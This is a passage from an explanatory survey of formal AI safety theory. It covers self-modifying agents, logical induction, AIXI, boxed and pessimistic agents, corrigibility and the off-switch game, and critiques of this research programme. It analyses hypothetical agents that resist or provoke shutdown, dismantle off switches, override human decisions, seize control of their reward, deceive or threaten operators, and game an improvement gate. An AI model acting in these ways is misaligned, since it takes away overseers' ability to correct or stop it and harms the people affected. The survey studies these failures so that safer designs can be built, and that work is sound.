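The agent has similar trouble learning from a copy of itself. Suppose it sees a copy facing the same decision take some action. It can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, but under model polymorphism it trusts copies about future decisions and not about the present one, so it still has to prove for itself that the action is safe. A commenter replied that this caution might be correct. If the agent could accept an action as safe merely because an agent like itself was going to take it, someone could tell the agent that it was about to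 take a certain action, and it would conclude that the action was safe and take it. The post's author then added the condition that the copy must have made the decision on its own.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a more basic objection to agents that act on proof. An agent can prove theorems of pure mathematics without observing anything, but its proofs about the environment depend on assumed prior probabilities, so those proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation. The book adds that AI's recent successes had come from a shift from logic towards statistical learning.

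Fallenstein and Soares agreed that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But a successor's source code is a mathematical object, and they expected self-improving AIs to use some kind of formal logic when they needed very high confidence in that code. They also expected the same difficulties to appear outside logic. There was some evidence for this, because a system by Paul Christiano and others that used probabilities instead of proofs to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

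An AI that reasons about a smarter successor would have to rely on mathematical claims it has not had time to prove. Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about such claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is a 7. If this is true, it follows logically from any statement, including $1 + 1 = 2$. The laws of probability require at least as much confidence in a conclusion as in whatever implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of $1 + 1 = 2$.

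Their alternative is to treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence $\varphi$ has a share that pays \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for $\varphi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process proves theorems, which gradually settle what the shares are worth.

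Suppose that a certain program only ever outputs even numbers, but the market keeps pricing "the next output is even" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait for the deductive process to settle the claim, collect its 50 cents of profit, and do the same with the next output. It never risks more than 50 cents, and its profits grow without limit. In general, a trader's position after $n$ days is worth

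$$\sum_{i \le n}\sum_{\varphi} q_i(\varphi)\,\bigl(W(\varphi) - \mathbb{P}_i(\varphi)\bigr)$$

where $q_i(\varphi)$ is the number of shares in $\varphi$ that it buys on day $i$ (negative if it sells), and $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in the possible world $W$ and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the market if this value never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit, taking into account all days and, on each day, every world that the theorems so far do not rule out. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market if a computer can generate its strategy in polynomial time, meaning reasonably efficiently. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, states the main theorem: for any deductive process, there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

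One consequence is that the price of each sentence has to settle down. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 45 cents and sell it above 55, earning at least 10 cents each time while never risking more than 45 cents. For similar reasons, the limiting prices are coherent, so if $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, the limiting price of $\varphi$ is no higher than that of $\psi$. Before the limit, the reasoner also learns patterns that it cannot yet prove. For example, if the late digits of $\pi$ are hard to predict, it comes to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

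Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor, their name for a reasoner that meets the criterion, learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, without running into the paradoxes of self-reference. This is the part of the result most relevant to the problem of successors. It gives the reasoner some confidence in its later beliefs, though not the certainty that Löb's theorem rules out. But the result is about beliefs, and the algorithm makes no decisions, even about which questions to spend time on.

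The logical induction criterion also gives no useful date by which a market's beliefs will be good. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion, so a logical inductor would still be one if its first billion days of prices were replaced with nonsense. A particular algorithm could in principle have better guarantees, but their bounds for their own are poor. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and sets prices that they cannot profit from, and the trader that would expose a given mistake may be very far down the list. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account of reasoning "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

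### Keeping the checker fixed

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* denies that the obstacle is a genuine problem. It proposes that the agent believe something about its own logic without adding that belief to its axioms. A commenter asked how such a belief could affect anything, since the original proofs still hold unless the rule for choosing actions also changes. This objection seems right for an agent that acts only on what its theory proves.

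A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, thinks the obstacle matters for an AI that rewrites itself all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter would be more excited by research that assumes the learning algorithm has a fixed top level and lets the AI below it become very powerful.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a working example of something similar, a programming system that can change how its own interpreter runs programs, but only if each change comes with a proof that the proof assistant Lean accepts. An untrusted language model can supply both the change and the proof. Every change must leave existing results the same. For example, the system accepts a change that lets a program use a number as a function that multiplies the number by its arguments. The expression `(2 3 4)`, which previously had no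 meaning, then gives 24, and 1 plus 2 still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

This approach avoids the obstacle because the gate checks each change against a local rule and doesn't have to predict what the modified system will decide. If each change preserves all the old results, so does any sequence of changes. However, this rule would also block a rewrite that corrected an old mistake. Amin's gate can use other rules, and a program can even change the rules at one level if a gate one level up approves, but the Lean kernel that checks the proofs stays fixed. Amin leaves some questions to logicians, including how far such repeated self-modification can go. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out that, more generally, any gate that accepts only proved improvements must miss infinitely many real ones.

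Research on tiling has moved from proofs towards expected value. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that cannot predict exactly what its future self will choose. If this uncertainty could lower the agent's expected utility by up to $\varepsilon$, the same $\varepsilon$ appears in the final result. Tiling is guaranteed only if this error also shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, for all the self-modifications it might make, which can change what it later observes. If the error stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the losses added up over successive rewrites, the possible loss after 1,000 rewrites would cover the whole scale, and the result would no longer guarantee anything.

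People who build self-improving systems today mostly do without proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, which would have needed a proof before changing its own code.

### A reliable agent with the wrong goal

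The strongest of these results bear on safety. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites while preserving a property such as never destroying the world. As with any safety proof, that justification is only as good as the specification and the world model.

The theorems work equally well for other goals. An agent that wanted as much diamond as possible could use the same methods to make sure that its successors wanted diamond too, and a logical inductor could learn accurate beliefs about how a harmful program behaves. Soares and Fallenstein describe the aim of this part of their agenda as an architecture that "can at least be aligned with some end goal", and they treat the choice of a good goal and corrigibility as separate problems. The work on successors mainly concerns whether an agent can reason coherently about itself, which both safe and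 dangerous self-improving AIs would need to do.

Moser and colleagues construct a simple example of an agent that reliably improves the wrong measure. In a version with ten tasks, a program can solve all ten but is too slow for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes the program fast at one task and breaks another. This raises the score by one, so a gate that accepts a rewrite if and only if it improves the score approves every one. After five rewrites, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. This happens even though the scores are accurate and nobody has tried to deceive the gate. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

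## What has been proved about agents that learn and accept correction?

Even if an agent keeps its goal every time it rewrites itself, it still has to learn how the world works, and the people who chose the goal may later find that they chose badly. Theorists have proved several results about learning without disaster and about accepting correction. Most of the learning results start from the idealised agent AIXI.

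### AIXI and its reward

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built AIXI from two existing theories. Decision theory gives the best action when the probabilities are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction supplies probabilities when they are not. In the form that *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) uses, AIXI's action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\;U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

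The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. A universal computer $U$ runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The formula includes only programs that reproduce the whole record of observations and rewards, and it weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. The square bracket holds the total reward up to the last step, $m$. The sums average over whatever the environment might return, and the maxima pick the best action at each later step.

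Suppose a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both match everything AIXI has seen. AIXI gives the shorter one $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much weight, but discards it after its first wrong prediction.

Genewein and colleagues list the assumptions: the environment is computable, simpler environments are more probable at the start, and someone has specified a time horizon or a discounting scheme. Under these assumptions, AIXI has the highest possible expected reward on average over all computable environments. This follows almost directly from AIXI's definition, but AIXI can still do badly in a particular environment, as Leike and Hutter showed. AIXI is also only "limit-computable", according to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but in general nobody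 could tell when it had settled.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains why AIXI would also be dangerous. Suppose its operators give rewards by pressing keys on a computer. One of AIXI's programs describes this arrangement correctly, so the evidence will probably come to favour it. If AIXI has some way to take control of the keyboard and neutralise anyone who might take it back, the formula selects that plan, because it brings the maximum reward for all the remaining steps. AIXI finds the plan because it has learned correctly how its rewards are produced, and a worse learner might never have found it.

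### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) changes the design so that the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The steps are grouped into episodes, and BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. Anything BoMAI causes outside the room therefore happens too late to affect the rewards it is trying to maximise.

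BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who is not the operator and who takes over for whole episodes. The chance that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from the takeover. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this chance shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any amount by which BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's also shrinks to zero.

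Safety is harder to prove, because BoMAI has to learn that the outside world is useless to it. It could model its reward as the number the operator types, or as the number stored in a certain memory cell, which somebody outside could later alter. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data equally well. But an agent that used the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that would change the stored number.

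Cohen and colleagues distinguish the two models by how much memory they need. They give a world model a starting weight proportional to $\lambda^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model uses during an episode and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. A model of the room alone doesn't have to simulate the outside world until the episode is over. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to simulate those events during the episode, which presumably takes more memory. With $\lambda = 1/2$, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million.

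They call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent caused in the same episode. The safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\lambda\to 0} P\left(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI plans only with benign models}\right) = 1$$

The theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues found that the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but comparing those environments is very different from comparing a room with the world around it. A harsher penalty on memory also favours false models that use little of it, so it may slow learning.

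The theorem guarantees only how the agent behaves in the limit, so an agent that did irreversible harm in its fortieth episode and planned harmlessly from then on would satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but they describe this argument as informal.

The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer in the room, and BoMAI would gain from tampering with it during an episode if it found a way. The design calls for a formally verified operating system with no outside connection.

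The operator also leaves the room having read what BoMAI wrote. BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and an operator who can't tell right answers from wrong ones could be convinced by a wrong one. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this kind of deception by trial and error, since the agent has no wider goals. They worry more that BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. They respond that it can act outside only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing.

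### A pessimist with a mentor

BoMAI depends on a locked door. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let their agent act in the open and make it cautious instead. The agent ranks its world models by how probable they are after the evidence so far, and takes models from the top of the list until together they have more than a fraction $\beta$ of the probability. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

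$$\pi^{\beta}_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is the set of models it took. Suppose $\beta = 0.95$ and the top three models have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.06. Together they have 0.96, so the agent stops there. A bold plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in these models, while a cautious one is worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. An agent that maximised expected reward would choose the bold plan, because the model that predicts trouble is so improbable. The pessimist compares 0.1 with 0.4 and chooses the cautious plan.

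Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can hand any decision to a mentor. It tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help goes to zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The designers do not have to describe $E$ or even think of it. With probability at least

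$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

the agent never makes $E$ happen for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world model $\mu$. The proof uses a second model, $\mu_E$, which matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $c_E$ is the weight of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. As long as $E$ has not happened, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can count against $\mu_E$. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep $\mu_E$ in the set, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then takes another action or asks the mentor.

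The guarantee may require $\beta$ to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period under the mentor's control could make $w(\mu)$ quite large, but $c_E$ stays the same because both models fit the evidence equally well. If each additional bit of description halves a model's weight, and the catastrophe takes 50 bits to describe, then $c_E$ is $2^{-50}$. Even with $w(\mu)$ at one half, a 99% guarantee needs $\beta$ to be within about $4\times10^{-18}$ of 1. An agent that pessimistic would have to take a vast number of unlikely models seriously and would probably depend on its mentor for a very long time. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long.

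The guarantee covers only events without a precedent, so if the mentor causes a harm once, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The theorem also applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every simple catastrophe would also avoid being the first to do many useful things.

Cohen and Hutter give an example of a subtler gap. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer will therefore, with probability 1, eventually become 99% sure that the choices are not fair coin flips, which is an unprecedented event. For a very pessimistic agent, the theorem implies that the mentor will almost certainly make the deciding choice. The agent can still bring a new event within one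 step of happening, as long as someone else takes that step.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

Neither of these agents is guaranteed to perform well by any particular time. In general environments, no agent can have such a guarantee without help. For example, one environment might have two doors, one leading to a reward and the other to a trap with no way out, while a second environment has the doors swapped. An agent with no other information has to guess, so in at least one of the two environments it has at least an even chance of choosing the trap. Its regret, meaning its shortfall compared with the best policy for each environment, therefore can't be small in both.

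The agent can avoid this problem if it has an adviser who knows which door is safe. Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning uses this idea by letting the agent pass some of its decisions to an adviser. It is part of her learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that tries to derive safety guarantees from the mathematics of learning. Cohen and Hutter report that in 2019 Kosoy proved a bound on regret for environments with traps. The bound requires an expert adviser, an agent that starts with a finite list of models including the true one, and an environment that is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

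A regret bound is more useful than an asymptotic guarantee because it limits the total loss, including early losses. But this bound requires a finite list of possible worlds, and it is hard to see how anyone could write such a list and be confident that the real world was on it. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, include every computable world.

### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

All these agents are supposed to avoid harm while they learn. Research on corrigibility starts from the possibility that something has gone wrong anyway, and asks whether the agent will let people stop it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, look for a utility function that meets five conditions:

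1. The agent shuts down if someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It creates other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious utility function rewards normal work if nobody presses the button and rewards shutting down if somebody does. Whether this works depends on the size of the reward for shutting down.

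Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but interfering either way reduces the value of its normal work to 9.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
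| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

If the reward for shutting down is 2, the agent does best by obstructing the programmers, but if it is 20, the agent does best by getting them to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Soares and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can influence the programmers in these ways, a low enough reward makes it prevent the button from being pressed and a high enough one makes it try to get the button pressed. The agent has a reason to leave the button alone only in the bottom row, where both cases are worth the same.

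Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, generalises the bottom row. It compensates the agent for being shut down, so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. A small side benefit can upset this balance. Suppose that dismantling the button frees a spare part and raises the value of normal work to 10.01. Making a press unlikely is then worth 10.009 instead of 10, so the agent dismantles the button to gain 0.009.

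Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the AI should want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself. Indifference alone does not achieve this, because an agent that gains nothing from a working switch has no reason to repair a broken one. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had met all five conditions.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

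*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a positive reason to keep its off switch. The robot's goal is to maximise a person's utility, but it does not know what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options are then worth:

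- **Acting immediately:** $0.6\times10 - 0.4\times10 = 2$
- **Switching itself off:** $0$
- **Waiting for a person who never errs:** $0.6\times10 + 0.4\times0 = 6$

Waiting beats the next best option by 4 because the person allows the action only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the next best option, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

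Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times10 - 0.4\,e\times10 = 6-10e$$

This beats acting immediately only if $e$ is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, and $p$ is at least one half, acting is worth $20p-10$ and waiting is worth $10p-10e$. So it waits only if

$$e < 1-p$$

The robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99% confident that it is right, it would overrule anyone who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. A superintelligence might be that confident about many things, and if its confidence were misplaced, it would keep running when people needed to switch it off.

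The paper's own model assumes a milder form of human error, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake, but the same tension remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

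Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

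### When the reward function has a bug

Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagined an agent that is unsure whether opiates or stimulants are better at giving people "internal satisfaction". It would learn from people's reactions, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them, because its programmers made a mistake in the rule for what counts as evidence.

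*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this doubt with worked examples. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's first game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a programming error that changes the minus sign to a plus. This robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes it whatever anyone says. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and $\theta$ is 1, so the person loses 50. That is an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain from the game.

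Carey then tries various shutdown buttons.

| Design | What the faulty robot does when told to shut down | Best average result for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Carries on | Negative |
| The programmers hard-code obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but there is a way round the button | Avoids the button | Negative |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do working robots | 0 |
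| The same, with compensation for shutting down | Shuts down if the detour costs a little, avoids the button if it gains a little | 0.9 or negative |

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot reasons correctly about what the person wants. But people need an off switch most when that assumption is false. Carey recommended a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and a robot with no incentive to remove the module and some incentive to keep it. He thought the framework could probably accommodate such a design, but did not construct one.

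Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, offers a newer answer to the problem of compensation. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent all changes to its goal without losing any reward, then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning to raise later predictions. It gains nothing by actually preventing a change, because the predictions already assume there is none. Hudson shows that this makes nearly any goal corrigible without sacrificing performance. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds, and in language models given the transformed goal in their prompt. It needs accurate predictions about a hypothetical case.

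A robot without bugs may still be unable to learn enough by watching people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling", which arises when every action that suits one goal also suits another. Suppose a guest either wants only tea or would be equally happy with tea or coffee, and the robot considers these equally likely. If the guest makes tea, the probability that they want only tea rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but that observation can't raise it to 1, even if the guest is perfectly rational.

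### Five scores instead of one

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims to meet all five conditions for corrigibility. The paper begins with an impossibility result about environments where the agent can shut down for a reward of zero, where it can replace all its later rewards with a larger constant, and where the reward function mistakenly gives catastrophes a positive score. No single reward function can meet the five conditions in every such environment. Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate scores, in order of priority:

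1. **Deference:** +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. **Usefulness:** the value of the task, between $-B$ and $B$.

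The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. With $B = 1$, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval then loses 14 points for deference, while truthfulness, impact and usefulness together can offset at most $8+3+2=13$. The agent therefore waits, with a safety margin of 1. The margins against lying and irreversible actions are 3 and 1, respectively.

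This agent waits because waiting scores well, whatever it thinks of the person's judgement. That avoids a paradox in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). As Nayebi summarises it, giving the person more information can make the robot in that game less willing to wait. But Nayebi proves that an agent can defer to people without benefiting them, and the reverse is also possible. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi assumes that they switch the agent off whenever its action would do worse than shutdown on average, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

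A real system would have to learn its scores, so Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors in them. For a single round, the chance of a safety failure is at most the total error multiplied by the sum of the reciprocals of the margins. With the weights above, that sum is $1+\tfrac13+1=\tfrac73$, so a total error of 0.01 limits the chance of failure to about 2.3%. The theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, although the abstract describes the error as an average. A learned score that is accurate on average could still violate this requirement by being badly wrong on a rare input.

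The theorem for many rounds is much weaker than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by $B$. The conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ more than five times the smallest margin, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/11. Rewards one step ahead then count for less than a tenth of present ones, and rewards two steps ahead for less than a hundredth. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for agents that look further ahead, but this doesn't help, because $B_{\max}$ grows with them.

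The bound on failure also gets more than eleven times looser with each additional round. Over ten rounds, it multiplies the error by more than two billion. The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds holds only if the lowest expected usefulness of a safe step equals $B$, the highest possible value, and even then the permitted error is zero.

These problems concern the proof, and the design might still work well in practice. But the weighted sum is a single reward, so separating the scores does not by itself avoid the impossibility result. If the agent could replace its future rewards with something larger than the whole sum, it would have a reason to do so. Nayebi would rule this out by hard-wiring the five scores, but then somebody has to protect them.

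### The assumptions side by side

Every one of these results needs either a well-informed agent or well-behaved people, and most need both.

| Result | Unbounded computation? | Truth among the agent's hypotheses? | Secure box? | Rational or reliable human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI's optimality (Hutter) | Yes | Yes, for successful learning | No | No |
| Unambitious agent (Cohen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | For useful work, but not for the safety theorem |
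| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Yes | Yes | No | The mentor must not cause the catastrophe |
| Delegative reinforcement learning (Kosoy) | No | Yes, in a finite list | No | Yes, an expert adviser |
| Utility indifference (Soares and colleagues) | No | The agent must predict both cases correctly | No, but it must gain nothing by avoiding the button | No |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | No | Yes, about what the person wants | No | Yes, or nearly so |
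| Five scores (Nayebi) | No | The scores must be accurate for every history | The scores must be tamper-proof | Only for the benefit to people |

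## What is the argument that this work should not dominate?

The theorems about safe and corrigible agents depend on assumptions that no existing AI system meets, and the theorists who proved them usually say so. Some critics go further and think that a hypothetical superintelligence is a poor starting point for most AI safety research, even when the mathematics is correct.

### Complaints before 2022

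Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), about the organization now called MIRI. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI's utility function was safe, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute then switched on a vastly superhuman AI. The formal definition might not capture what the programmers valued, or their values might themselves lead somewhere terrible. The AI might also have a flawed model of the world that caused no trouble until it had changed its surroundings a great deal. Karnofsky thought the plan would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", and that complex plans usually fail without feedback.

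He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. But he accepted the theorists' premise that a small mistake could be fatal, and argued that it applied to their proofs too, since a wrong assumption in a proof is also a mistake. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, read a draft and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in writing.

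Karnofsky also thought the institute was neglecting a safer kind of AI, one that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the decision to the user. He expected that a very advanced tool of this kind could help so much with the safety problem that it would make any earlier theory irrelevant.

Two later works questioned the programme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, argued that researchers could study accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, using examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which has an exact definition and obeys simple laws, or like evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that nobody can reduce to a simple formula. If it is more like fitness, there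 may be no compact theory of ideal agents on which to base a safety proof.

### How strong is the claim?

Hendrycks published two versions of the critique in 2022. In the milder one, he and Thomas Woodside say that research that assumes a superintelligence and tries to prove it completely safe should not be the only approach, and they offer their own programme as a complement to existing work. In the harsher one, an appendix to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, he and Mazeika call the ultimate goal of such research intractable. They argue that people who work with dangerous technologies know they can't eliminate risk, while abstract research treats safe AI as a mathematical puzzle whose solution is zero risk.

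The milder claim is easy to accept but has little bearing on priorities, since a field that put 90% of its effort into idealised agents and 10% into testing would satisfy it. The harsher claim would leave almost no reason to look for proofs of complete safety, but it needs much more support. The view that this work should not dominate lies somewhere between the two.

Both versions concede something to the other side. Hendrycks and Woodside say that mathematical guarantees would be the ideal outcome and that imagining an all-powerful, all-knowing AI can be a useful exercise. They also grant that such research is obviously relevant to human survival, while the relevance of an experiment on a current model takes more explaining. Hendrycks and Mazeika object to abstract proposals for making AI safe, but not to abstract work that clarifies goals or uncovers possible failures. They also admit that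 existing empirical safety work would lose much of its intellectual value after a paradigm shift in machine learning, though not its effect on how people think about safety.

It is less clear how many people hold the view being criticized. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), denies that MIRI ever hoped to get everything right from pure theory. He adds that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe even in principle, and that MIRI knew this from the start. His denial fits MIRI's 2013 post on the limits of proof. Tegmark and Omohundro do want a guarantee, but they published their proposal a year after the critique.

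Two of the critics' objections concern what is possible. One is that complete proofs are probably out of reach for systems like neural networks. The other is that researchers in this area usually imagine a single superintelligence that no other AI can restrain, and so assume that it will exploit every gap between a measure and what people want. The remaining three objections concern how research succeeds or fails in practice, and they apply to any programme that spends years on idealised agents before working on a real system, even if no one expects certainty.

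### Research without feedback

Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so researchers who start from a hypothetical superintelligence have nothing specific to examine. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that these researchers therefore get extremely sparse feedback and can't easily tell whether they are making progress.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that good ideas are common in machine learning, and that the field advances by trying them and quickly discarding the ones that fail. They add that people tend to discover the crucial variables in a complex system by accident, while using or testing it, and that large working systems have generally grown out of small working ones. Researchers tried to design image recognition from applied mathematics but gave up decades ago, and Hendrycks and Mazeika suspect that abstract safety research could be equally ineffective.

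Theorists can get quick feedback by checking whether a design meets its own definition. Marcello's waterfall, an endless sequence of theories that each trust the next, got past the Löbian obstacle, but the procrastination paradox exposed its weakness before anyone had to build it. Proposals for corrigibility have likewise failed to meet a list of five conditions. This feedback can't show whether the definition describes real systems. In Carey's shutdown game, a robot ignores its operators because of a sign error in its code. A theorist has to think of that case, while someone who runs many robots may come across it.

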